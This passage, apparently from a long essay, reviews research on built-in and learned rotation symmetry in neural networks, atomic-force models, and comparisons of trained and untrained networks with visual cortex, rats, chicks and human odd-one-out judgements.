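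Building finer rotations into a network reduces error up to a point. In *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (2019), the error on rotated digits was 2.87 percent for a conventional network, 1.02 percent for a network built to respect four rotations, 0.84 percent with eight and 0.83 percent with twenty.

More surprisingly, building in rotation symmetry also helped on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles are nearly always upright. Cohen and Welling reduced the error of one standard network from 9.44 to 8.84 percent with rotations, and to 7.59 percent with rotations and reflections. This is probably because edges and textures occur at every angle, even though whole animals and vehicles rarely do.

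### Where people don't ignore rotation

If someone writes a 9 that is exactly an upside-down 6, a network that is invariant to half-turns must give both digits the same label, however it is trained. This is a counterexample to the claim in the survey *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Gerken, Aronsson and colleagues, 2021) that in classification the identification of images "should be completely independent of how they are transformed".

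The low errors on rotated digits suggest that real handwriting seldom causes this problem. Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the digits, so a network that could only guess between them would get about 10 percent of the test wrong. The actual error was 2.28 percent or less, which means that most handwritten sixes and nines differ in something besides orientation, perhaps in how straight the stem is. Results on upright digits broadly support this. In *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, building in four rotations raised the error on upright digits slightly, from 0.91 to 0.99 percent, but building in two, including the half-turn that can make a six look like a nine, lowered it to 0.87 percent.

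Faces are a clearer case of a mismatch with people. Robert Yin's *Looking at Upside-Down Faces* (1969) showed that turning pictures upside down harms people's memory for faces more than their memory for other things usually seen upright, such as houses and aeroplanes. A network with built-in rotation invariance would recognise an upside-down face exactly as well as an upright one. This would be correct, since a person doing a handstand is still the same person, but the network's design would guarantee that it differed from human perception.

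### Rotated detectors that nobody built in

Rotation structure also appears in networks without group convolution. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its early layers contain families of units that detect the same pattern at different angles. One family has ten curve detectors, and others detect lines, edges, and boundaries between fine and coarse texture. When they slowly rotated an image that activated one curve detector, the others responded one after another.

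The connections between units follow the same pattern. A curve detector in one layer excites the detector for the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one for the opposite orientation, and the spatial arrangement of these weights rotates with the curve. Group convolution requires the weight between two units to depend only on their relative orientation. InceptionV1 follows this rule approximately, since some families have gaps and some members have slightly different connections. Olah and colleagues also chose several of their examples because the weights were unusually clean.

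In the middle layers, rotated families become less common and mirrored pairs become more common. For example, the network has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later unit combines them to detect dog heads facing either way.

The statistics of photographs could explain this progression. Edges and curves occur at all angles, so a network that has to recognise objects benefits from detectors at all angles. Dogs face left about as often as right but are seldom upside down, which would favour mirrored pairs of head detectors over rotated families of them.

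Augmentation is a second possible cause, at least of the mirrored pairs. Navarro and Wilkinson (2026), in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, mention that the network that made convolution popular in 2012 trained on mirrored copies of its pictures, and this has been common practice since. Engineers seldom train on photographs turned by large angles, so augmentation is a weaker explanation for the rotated curve and edge detectors. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, take the success of vision transformers, which lack built-in equivariance, as a sign that both augmentation and training data matter a good deal. To separate the two causes, an experimenter would have to train otherwise identical networks with and without the mirrored copies and count the mirrored pairs in each.

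Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies by design and the other half were rotation-invariant. They didn't try to tune it, and its accuracy was terrible. Even so, it learned curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for fur parting in a particular direction. InceptionV1 has the same kinds of detectors, but its families of rotated copies are less regular.

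Image networks and the visual cortex both have edge detectors. Convolution favours this agreement because its small windows suit local patterns. InceptionV1's edge detectors also come in sets that are rotated versions of one another, though nothing in its layers required this.

### Teaching rotation with augmented data

Training on rotated copies usually makes a network only approximately equivariant. An ensemble averages the outputs of many networks that have the same design but start from different random weights. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, this average is exactly equivariant throughout training, even though the individual networks are not.

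The conditions concern the data, the starting weights and the architecture. Training must draw its transformations evenly from the whole group, and the error for a transformed answer to a transformed input must equal the error for the original answer to the original input. The group must also be compact, a technical condition that rotations meet and unlimited shifts don't. Any set of starting weights must be as likely as its transformed versions, which is true when the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, as they usually are. Finally, transforming a permitted layer must give another permitted layer, and the non-linear steps must be equivariant. An ordinary convolutional network qualifies for 90-degree rotations because a three-by-three filter keeps its shape when turned, but a network whose filters have a lopsided outline doesn't, because turning them changes that outline.

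The proof rests on one identity. Write Φ_A for the network with weights A. Then

Φ_A(gx) = g Φ_{g⁻¹A}(x)

Giving a network a turned picture has the same effect as turning its filters back, giving it the original picture, and then turning the output. When the training data contain every orientation equally, a network that starts with turned filters goes through a turned version of the same training. Each starting network is as likely as its turned versions, so the same is true of each trained network. The average over all trained networks therefore doesn't favor any orientation.

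The theorem is strictly about the average over all possible training runs, so the researchers tested a finite ensemble of 1,000 small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits with random quarter turns. For each picture, they counted how many of its four orientations the ensemble labeled the same as the upright one. The average was 3.97 out of 4 for digits and 3.89 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which were nothing like the training data. Ensembles with lopsided filters, which break the theorem's condition, scored 3.91 and 3.66, a smaller drop than one might expect.

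A single network has no such guarantee. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, explain that if a network's weights are exactly symmetric, training on augmented data keeps them symmetric. But this symmetry may be unstable, so that any small deviation grows during training. They prove that a strong enough penalty on the asymmetric part of the weights brings the network back to symmetry. In their experiments with a very weak penalty, the networks drifted away from symmetry despite the augmentation.

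With augmentation, the designer still chooses the symmetry and decides the right answer after each transformation. Whoever prepared the rotated digits decided that an upside-down 6 keeps the label "6", although most people would read it as a 9. The ensemble theorem also holds for bad choices, such as mirrored road signs that keep their old labels. If a network without rotation layers learns from rotated copies to ignore orientation, its agreement with people about orientation is no more independent of the designer's choices than that of a network with group convolution.

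### Rigid bodies: built-in and learned rotation at scale

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) used a physics problem to compare building a symmetry into a network with teaching it, when data and computing power are plentiful. A simulator let between 3 and 10 solid objects move under gravity and collide. The network had to predict the objects' next positions from their surfaces at two successive moments. If the whole scene is rotated, including the direction of gravity, the correct answer rotates with it. One network was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer with equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts built into its layers.

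The standard transformer also had considerable built-in structure. Both networks treated the pieces of surface as an unordered collection and moved each object as a rigid whole. In both, half of the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate inputs to one another, could only connect pieces of the same object. The experiment therefore compares networks with and without these spatial symmetries, but both were given information about which pieces belong to which object.

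In one series of runs, Brehmer and colleagues held computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. With few examples, the equivariant network did much better than the standard transformer. Augmenting the standard transformer's training data with transformed copies closed this gap if the network went through the data thousands of times, with new transformations on each pass. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network was still ahead.

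In the other series, data were practically unlimited and the computing budget C ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The best error L that each network could reach followed a power law:

L = 1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer

L = 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant transformer

At every budget tested, the equivariant network had roughly half the error of the standard one. According to the first formula, the standard transformer needs 2^(1/0.268), or about 13 times, as much computation to halve its error. The exponents are equal within their margins of uncertainty, so there is no clear sign that the advantage shrinks with scale. (Taken literally, the two curves would meet at around 10²⁷ operations, but that is a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment.)

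The equivariant network's advantage may be smaller in practice, because C is an idealised count of operations and the software for that network made poorer use of the hardware. Two networks with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. Brehmer and colleagues also tested only one problem and two kinds of network.

Results on other problems are mixed. Navarro and Wilkinson trained small networks to measure how well rod-shaped molecules line up in simulated pictures of liquid crystals. Networks with between 4 and 256 rotations built in beat ordinary networks of about the same size, both with and without augmentation, and more rotations gave lower errors. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared networks that predict the forces between atoms and found that scaling exponents depend on the architecture. If so, the relative gap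 between two designs changes with scale.

### Proteins and atomic forces

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's series of systems for predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes, is the best-known case of engineers removing a built-in symmetry. In AlphaFold 2, the structure module, which places the atoms, gives each amino acid its own position and orientation and measures everything else relative to these. Rotating the whole protein rotates these reference positions and orientations with it, so the measurements stay the same. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 replaced this module with a simpler network that works directly on atom coordinates and trains on randomly rotated and shifted copies of protein structures.

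Brehmer and colleagues report that AlphaFold 3's developers, and those of a similar system for small molecules, found no benefit from equivariant architectures. This is good evidence that a protein model can succeed without rotational symmetry built into its layers. But random rotations of the training data supplied the symmetry, so the finding is not evidence that the model would have learned it without help.

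Since then, much of the debate has moved to models of atomic forces. Chemists simulate a material by computing the force on every atom again and again, and networks can do this much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. Turning a molecule must leave its energy unchanged and turn the forces along with it. In October 2026, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 trained models for this and other physical requirements. They turned small clusters of atoms at random, measured the deviation d from perfect symmetry, and converted it into a score of e^(−d/λ), where λ sets how strict the test is. A perfect model scores 1. A separate test covered reflections. Three of the models show the pattern:

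| Model | Symmetry built in | Rotation score | Reflection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | Rotations and reflections | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPA-4-Pro | Rotations only | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| PET-OAM-XL | Neither | 0.000 | 0.301 |

Nearly all models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, while those that had to learn it entirely from data scored close to zero. Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest adding more rotated copies to the training data of the low-scoring models. Some models without built-in reflection symmetry had learned it and others had not, and the amount of training data alone did not explain the difference.

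Even a small deviation can bring the symmetry score close to zero. The scale λ is 0.001, so a deviation of 0.01 gives e^(−10), or about 0.00005. PET-OAM-XL scored 0.997 on another test, of whether its forces are consistent with its energies.

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how much the imperfect symmetry matters in a model of the same PET family. They gave the model each structure in many orientations, rotated every prediction back to the original orientation, and calculated the spread of the results. For a typical structure, this spread was 10 percent of the model's total error for energies and 31 percent for forces, so most of the error had other causes.

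Domina and colleagues also followed the model through training. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its predictions hardly depended on the molecule's orientation. This was right for energies but wrong for forces, which should turn with the molecule. Then, quite suddenly, the predicted forces began to turn with it. The untrained network, with random weights, was already insensitive to orientation, so even a design that its makers call unconstrained started out strongly biased towards rotation invariance.

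Designers can also leave rotational symmetry out of the layers and specify it in the training objective. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes TransIP, a standard transformer whose objective has an extra term that rewards it when its representation of a molecule changes to match the molecule's rotation.

By contrast, at least one force model learned locality without being built to. Most models in this field connect each atom only to neighbours within a fixed distance that engineers choose by hand. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that received the type and coordinates of every atom and let any atom influence any other. After it was trained on a large collection of molecules, its attention, which measures how strongly one atom influences another inside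 the network, was nevertheless weaker between atoms farther apart.

In the early layers, attention fell roughly as 1/r², where r is the distance between two atoms, and in later layers roughly as 1/r. The drop in the early layers came at around 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is also where engineers usually set the limit. These figures are averages. Some attention heads attended to a certain number of nearest atoms regardless of distance, and a few attended more to distant atoms than to near ones.

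Kreiman and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented physics to test whether the resemblance to the laws of electrostatics was a coincidence. They assigned each real molecular shape an energy equal to the sum of 1/r^α over all pairs of atoms, with α set to 1, 2 or 4. Attention fell more steeply with distance when the invented law was steeper. The exponents of this decline were far from the true values with little data, but came closer as the data and the network grew. The transformer had learned the dependence on distance from the energies, much as Neyshabur's fully connected network learned local windows from photographs.

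Those energies, unlike the labels on photographs, don't depend on human perception. In the main experiment, they came from quantum-mechanical calculations. But the input already included the concept of an atom.

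## Untrained convolutional networks compared with visual cortex

Untrained networks are the cleanest test of what architecture alone contributes to a network's resemblance to a brain. When a trained network resembles a brain, it is hard to tell whether the resemblance comes from its designers' choices or from what it learned from data. An untrained network has random weights and has learned nothing, so any resemblance must come from its architecture or from the way researchers measure resemblance.

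Researchers measure the resemblance between a network and visual cortex in two main ways. In the first, they record how a neuron or a small piece of brain tissue responds to many pictures, and fit a linear formula that predicts each response from the network's activity. The network's score is how well the formula predicts responses to new pictures. In the second, called representational similarity analysis, they make one table for the brain and one for the network, each listing how much the responses to each pair of pictures differ. The score is the correlation between the two tables, which is high if pictures that produce very different activity in the brain also do so in the network.

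The first method involves some learning even when the network's weights are random, because researchers fit the formula to brain recordings. The fitted formula can use the helpful random features and leave out the rest.

### Widening random networks

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University used the first method in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they built dozens of random networks of three kinds: convolutional networks, vision transformers and fully connected networks. They then widened each network's last layer to give it orders of magnitude more random features.

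Visual information passes through the cortex in stages. Primary visual cortex (V1) comes first and responds to simple local patterns. V4 is in the middle, and inferior temporal cortex (IT) is near the end and responds to whole objects. Kazemian and colleagues used recordings from single neurons in V4 and IT of macaque monkeys. They also used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of people looking at photographs, taken from the Natural Scenes Dataset. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels.

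Convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks all predicted the responses somewhat better as they grew wider, but the convolutional networks improved far more. In monkey IT, some of the wide untrained convolutional networks did about as well as AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that was trained on ImageNet. In people, the best of them came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70 percent of its score in higher regions. Transformers and fully connected networks did much worse than the convolutional networks, even with the same number of features.

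In one of two further experiments on which parts of the convolutional design mattered, Kazemian and colleagues removed the non-linear step between layers. The scores dropped sharply, and widening the network no longer helped. This is expected because, without that step, the layers compute only weighted sums of the pixels, so extra random features give the linear formula nothing it couldn't compute from the pixels directly.

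In the other experiment, the researchers rearranged the pixels so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a small patch. The scores fell again and widening the network helped less, although it had about as many weights as before. ScienceBlog describes this as a loss of spatial locality, but rearranging the pixels also breaks shift symmetry, as with the shuffled digits in the section on translation. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two assumptions mattered more.

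Kazemian and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of their best untrained network, using Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene. It performed far worse than a classifier trained on AlexNet's features. The random features could predict much of the activity in visual cortex, but they did not make types of scene easy to tell apart. A high brain score is therefore limited evidence that a network shares human concepts.

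Bonner argues that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, changes to the architecture alone could never produce brain-like systems. The results support a weaker version of his argument. Architecture accounts for most of AlexNet's score in the early regions of the human brain's visual system, but less of it in the higher regions, which are more involved in recognising objects. AlexNet is also an old and fairly small network. In their commentary on the paper, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) say only that structure alone "can help to explain" the resemblance.

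Untrained transformers agree only weakly with the brain, but according to ScienceBlog, heavily trained networks with very different architectures often reach similar levels of agreement. If transformers start well below convolutional networks and reach the same level after training, the training must have supplied what the architecture lacked. That would be better evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than a high score from a network that already agreed closely with the brain before training.

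A network with random weights can still contain information about the brain if its architecture was chosen using brain data. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search that kept the convolutional architectures with the highest brain scores. With random weights, the selected architectures scored higher than trained classification networks on both of the usual measures, but the search had already fitted these architectures to brain data.

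### The dispute over primary visual cortex

Some researchers have reported that untrained networks resemble V1 more closely than trained ones do. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) used representational similarity analysis to compare a small convolutional network, before and after training, with fMRI scans of three people who had looked at 720 pictures of objects. At V1 the untrained network scored 0.053 and the trained one 0.022, although the trained network labeled 75 percent of its test pictures correctly and the untrained one was at chance, 10 percent.

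Leutenegger has since added a revision note saying that this central result is not robust. The untrained network's lead slightly reverses if each unit is first rescaled to have the same average and spread over the pictures. The trained network also does better with a fitted linear readout. The untrained network keeps its lead under one other measure of distance between responses. A separate result still holds with rescaled units: the trained network does better in an object-selective area further along the visual system.

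Other results in the revised paper are also reasons for caution. The network was trained on pictures 32 pixels wide, but the comparison used pictures 224 pixels wide. With the smaller pictures, the two networks scored almost the same, 0.046 and 0.045. A table of dissimilarities based only on each picture's brightness scored 0.054 at V1, as much as the untrained network.

Leutenegger later traced the reversal to how researchers prepare the brain data (*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, 2026). Each voxel has its own average level of response across pictures. If these averages stay in the data, they can dominate the table of dissimilarities.

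An invented example with three voxels shows how. Suppose that their average responses over all pictures are 2, 8 and 14. One picture produces 3, 6 and 15, and another produces 1, 10 and 13. The correlation between these two patterns is 0.85, so the brain's responses to the two pictures appear very similar. Subtracting the averages turns the patterns into (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), which are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. The subtraction alone has changed the measured similarity from high to the lowest possible.

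When the shared profile stays in, V1's table mostly reflects how strongly each picture drives V1 overall, which depends on the picture's contrast. The untrained network's table has more of this kind of structure than the trained network's, so it matches V1's table better. Leutenegger tested this explanation on the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. With the standard preparation, which removes the profile, the untrained network trailed the trained one by 0.012. Before loading the unprocessed data, Leutenegger recorded a prediction that the untrained network would move ahead if the profile stayed in. It did, by 0.116, and in all eight people. When Leutenegger removed the structure due to overall response strength from both tables, the untrained network fell behind again, by 0.009.

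To see how much other choices mattered, Leutenegger ran 28 distinct versions of the similarity analysis on each set of data:

| Brain data | Untrained network ahead | Trained network ahead | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, three people | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset, standard preparation | 0 | 13 | 15 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset, shared profile left in | 1 | 10 | 17 |

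The 28 versions are far from independent because they use the same pictures and people, but an author who ran only one could have reported almost any ranking. A fitted linear formula avoids this particular problem because it includes a constant for each voxel, which absorbs the voxel's average. With this method, the trained network was ahead in both datasets, and in all eight people in the larger one.

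Some evidence still doesn't fit. In the original data, the untrained network stays ahead under Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two patterns. Subtracting a shared profile can't change that distance. Leutenegger has no explanation for this, and also reports that 24 of 88 predictions recorded in advance failed.

A companion paper, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, claimed that training makes networks less like V1. It now has two corrections. One concerns a software fault that affected two of the four training methods, and the other withdraws the claim that the decline is robust.

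With the fitted formula, the dispute and the results of Kazemian and colleagues are compatible. Their untrained networks came close to matching a trained one in early visual cortex but did not surpass it. In one of Leutenegger's tests on the Natural Scenes Dataset, the untrained network scored 0.342, about 87 percent of the trained network's 0.395. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and local contrast on a coarse grid scored higher than both, at 0.417. In these data, matching V1 evidently takes little more than a record of where a picture is bright and where it has contrast. Agreement at this level is therefore very weak evidence that a network shares people's concepts.

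### Rats and newborn chicks

Experiments on animals' behaviour can test something closer to a concept, such as whether the animal recognises an object after it has moved or turned. Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, compared rats with VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers. In earlier experiments, rats had learned to tell two objects apart despite changes in size, position and orientation. Muratore and colleagues gave the network the same pictures, blurred and with added noise to match rats' poor eyesight, and shifted and tilted to imitate head movements. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple linear model that tests whether the layer's activity can be used to tell which of the two objects was in the picture.

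The rats found some views harder than others. Across views, their accuracy correlated with that of the probes, reaching about 0.8 in the middle layers of the trained network. The correlation was as high for a network with random weights, but only in its deepest convolutional layers. Muratore and colleagues then tried an untrained fully connected network with the same number of layers and about as many weights, and it didn't match the rats at any depth. Since neither network was trained, the difference must come from the convolutional network's local filters and pooling.

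The untrained network did much worse on two harder tests. In one, a mask with randomly placed holes covered most of the object. The rats' accuracy hardly dropped, and the trained network matched it in its final layers, but the untrained network didn't match it at any layer. In the other, the rats judged whether distorted versions of a three-lobed object still counted as the original, and then judged the same shapes reduced to outlines. About 70 percent of their judgements stayed the same. The untrained network's consistency was close to chance at every layer, while the trained network matched the rats only in its final layers.

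The masks also showed which parts of the object mattered for recognition. Rats relied on the tips of the three lobes, while the untrained network relied on their base, and its map of important regions was negatively correlated with the rats' map. The trained network's map had little in common with the rats' map either. Convolution favours agreement with rats about moved, resized and turned objects, but agreement about hidden objects and outlines depends on training.

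Unlike the rats in such experiments, newborn chicks have no prior visual experience, and researchers can control everything they see. In an experiment by Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks chose between this object and an unfamiliar one, shown from 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. They tended to stay with the familiar object even when they had never seen it from that side.

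Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, recreated the chamber in a video game engine and collected pictures from the viewpoint of a simulated animal moving around in it. They then trained networks on these pictures without labels and used linear probes to test whether the networks could tell the two objects apart from new viewpoints. Guessing gives 50 percent. These are the scores of two convolutional networks, before and after training with a method that rewards similar representations for altered copies of the same picture:

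| Network | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The contribution of architecture depends on which architecture one tests. Random weights gave about a quarter of the final improvement over guessing in the small network and about 86 percent in the large one. An experimenter who tested only one of them might therefore misjudge how much learning matters.

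Pandey and colleagues also tested vision transformers. Making an untrained transformer larger didn't help, though it had helped with convolutional networks. After training on views from the chamber, with only the pictures' timing to indicate which ones belonged together, the transformers matched or exceeded the chicks but did somewhat worse than convolutional networks trained the same way. Most of them also did well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks. A learner without convolution can therefore acquire this ability from very plain scenery. Pandey and colleagues roughly estimate that the 80,000 pictures they used amount to four hours of visual experience, much less than the chicks had.

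The probes had more help than the chicks. Pandey and colleagues trained the probes with correct labels on 11 ranges of viewpoint and tested them on the twelfth, while each chick saw its object from one range and received no labels. To check whether the result depended on the labels, they also trained an additional network part, without labels, to reconstruct pictures of the familiar object, then compared how well it reconstructed the two objects. Reconstruction errors were smaller for the familiar object in the convolutional network and in three of the four transformers.

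### The biological origin of convolution

These comparisons are less impressive because engineers drew on studies of the brain when they invented convolutional networks. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. They identified what they called simple cells, which respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle in a particular place, and complex cells, which respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle anywhere within a somewhat larger area. They proposed that each complex cell combines the outputs of many simple cells.

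In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this proposal into a network, the neocognitron. It alternates layers of local pattern detectors, repeated across the picture, with layers that pool the detectors' outputs over nearby positions. At the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks of a similar design. This work led to LeNet, an early network for recognizing handwritten digits, and eventually to AlexNet.

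The argument from convolutional networks to shared concepts is therefore circular in two ways. Designers built in structure that favours agreement with people, and they took part of that structure from the visual cortex, with which Kazemian and colleagues then compared the networks. If a network is based on a rough description of the cortex, finding that it resembles the cortex mainly confirms that the description was good. The same applies to the comparison with transformers and fully connected networks, whose designers weren't copying visual cortex.

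A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that this design evolved because it is useful for recognising objects. Engineers building object-recognition systems face the same regularities in the world as animals do, and they kept Fukushima's idea because it worked on photographs, not because it resembled the cat's visual cortex. On this view, engineers could have found the design without copying the brain, but copying was faster.

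The fully connected networks of Neyshabur and of Ingrosso and Goldt support this reply because they learned local filters without any information about cortex. Pandey and colleagues suggest that brains may do something similar before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity pass across a developing animal's retina, and a general-purpose network can learn a convolutional organisation from the kind of local structure these waves have. If so, even the chick's "built-in" structure would be partly learned, though from signals its own body produces.

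The main objection to the comparison is that cortex doesn't share weights. Each neuron has its own connections, and biologists know of no mechanism that copies their strengths to neurons elsewhere in the cortex. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls weight sharing and the maps that result from it crude approximations of the layout of cortex. Visual cortex also devotes far more neurons to the centre of gaze than to the edges of the visual field, so people have to look directly at text to read it, whereas an ideal convolutional network handles every position equally well.

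This objection weakens the circularity in one respect. Designers took local detectors and pooling from biology, but the cortex does not have exactly the same filters at every position. Identical filters may still describe the outcome of learning fairly well, since neurons at different positions receive similar input and could develop similar filters. Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected network developed near-copies of one filter in this way.

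Testing an untrained network with local windows and separate random weights at each position, like the middle network in each of Neyshabur's sets of three, would help show how much weight sharing contributes to the brain scores. If it scored as well as a convolutional network, most of the resemblance to cortex would come from locality and pooling, which designers copied from it.

### Untrained language models

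A shared design can also make networks resemble each other when that design was not copied from a brain. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the internal activity of language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if two models arrange the same inputs in a similar way. Pairs of trained models scored 0.612 on average in a baseline comparison, while pairs of models with random weights scored 0.864.

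The result weakens the case that similarity between trained models shows they have found the same structure in the world, because models with random weights have learned nothing yet agree more than trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement comes from the architecture. The models are all transformers that process the same text in roughly the same way. Training may then make them less similar, because each model has its own data and reaches its own solution.

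Part of the 0.864 may be an artefact of the measure, centred kernel alignment. Gröger and colleagues found that scores of this kind, based on squared cross-covariance, rise with network width even for unrelated representations. Usama and Chang cite work showing that centred kernel alignment can approach its maximum when there are few inputs and each has many values. Applying Gröger and colleagues' shuffling correction would show how much of the gap between random and trained models remains.

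Another result from the same study doesn't depend on random models. Trained models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most got right (0.830), and a nearest-neighbour measure gave the same ordering. One would expect the reverse if similarity came from a shared and accurate picture of reality. Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the result.

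## Trained image models compared with human judgements of similarity and shape

If built-in symmetry were the main source of agreement with people, trained convolutional networks should match human judgements better than trained vision transformers, which have less built-in spatial structure. Convolutional networks predict brain activity much better than transformers before training, but training could remove that lead.

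### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the one that least resembles the other two. A candelabra is the obvious choice when the other objects are a cat and a dog, but people disagree when they are a knife and a table. Each answer shows which two objects the person considers most similar, without the person having to rate similarity numerically.

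A network turns each picture i into a list of numbers x_i. An experimenter can then compute the cosine similarity of each pair:

S(i, j) = (x_i · x_j) / (|x_i| |x_j|)

The cosine similarity between a network's lists of numbers for two pictures is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Among three pictures, the network's odd one out is the one that is not in the most similar pair. If cat and dog score 0.8, cat and candelabra 0.3, and dog and candelabra 0.2, the odd one out is the candelabra.

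In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared such choices with 1.46 million human answers about THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Guessing gives 33.3 percent agreement, and people disagree with one another too often for any model to exceed about 67.2 percent. The researchers scored each network directly, and again after fitting a linear transformation of its representation to some of the human answers. They tested the fitted version on objects left out of the fitting.

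Sixteen of the networks differed in architecture but shared their training data, objective and settings. Their accuracy at labelling ImageNet pictures ranged from 71.7 to 80.8 percent, but their fitted odd-one-out scores all fell between 55.0 and 56.1 percent. The training objective mattered more than architecture. Direct scores for one architecture, ResNet-50, ranged from 39.6 percent, when it was trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, to 52.8 percent, when it was trained with a variant of the usual classification objective.

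All 16 networks were convolutional, however, so they can't show whether convolution itself matters. CLIP, a family of models that learned to match pictures with their captions, offers a better test because it includes both convolutional networks and transformers. These are some of the fitted scores:

| Network | Type | Training data | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, one training recipe | Convolutional | ImageNet | 56.0% |
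| ResNet-152, another recipe | Convolutional | ImageNet | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet | 50.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | A larger version of ImageNet | 56.5% |
| CLIP RN50x64 | Convolutional | Pictures with captions | 61.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Transformer | Pictures with captions | 60.6% |

Convolutional and transformer CLIP models trained with the same data and objective scored very similarly. The five convolutional models scored between 59.9 and 61.1 percent, and the three transformers between 60.5 and 60.7 percent.

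The prediction fits better among networks trained only on ImageNet, where ViT-B/16 scores more than five points below the better ResNet-152. But changing only ResNet-152's training recipe lowers its score by about as much, even though the second recipe made it better at labelling pictures. The gap in direct scores is wider, at 38.3 percent for ViT-B/16 and 51.0 percent for ResNet-50. These two networks also had different training objectives, and some ResNet-50s trained with other objectives scored only about 42 percent. Convolution may help when data are limited, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

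Agreement also depended on the concept. Networks represented animals and food well, and sports equipment and royal objects poorly. The best models of both types levelled off at 60 to 61.5 percent, even though the collections of captioned images ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. A model built directly from people's answers reached about 64 percent.

### Fine and broad distinctions

A later study by an overlapping team, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), found that vision transformers' judgements differed most from people's on broad categories. The team collected new odd-one-out judgements from people on three kinds of triplet: those that mixed broadly different categories, those that required fine distinctions within one category, and those that tested where one category ends and another begins.

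The researchers then tried to correct the disagreement. They fitted one large model to the human answers from THINGS, used it to generate simulated human judgements about ImageNet pictures, and trained several vision transformers further on those judgements. They called the result AligNet.

| Distinction | Original transformers | After AligNet training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
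| Between broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| At a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

(A model can score higher than people agree with one another because the correct answer is the majority's choice, which is more stable than any one person's.)

The lowest score for broad categories, 36.1 percent, is barely better than guessing. In that model, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the extra training, lizards moved closer to other animals. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern among networks, which agreed on which inputs are neighbours but much less on how the inputs are arranged overall.

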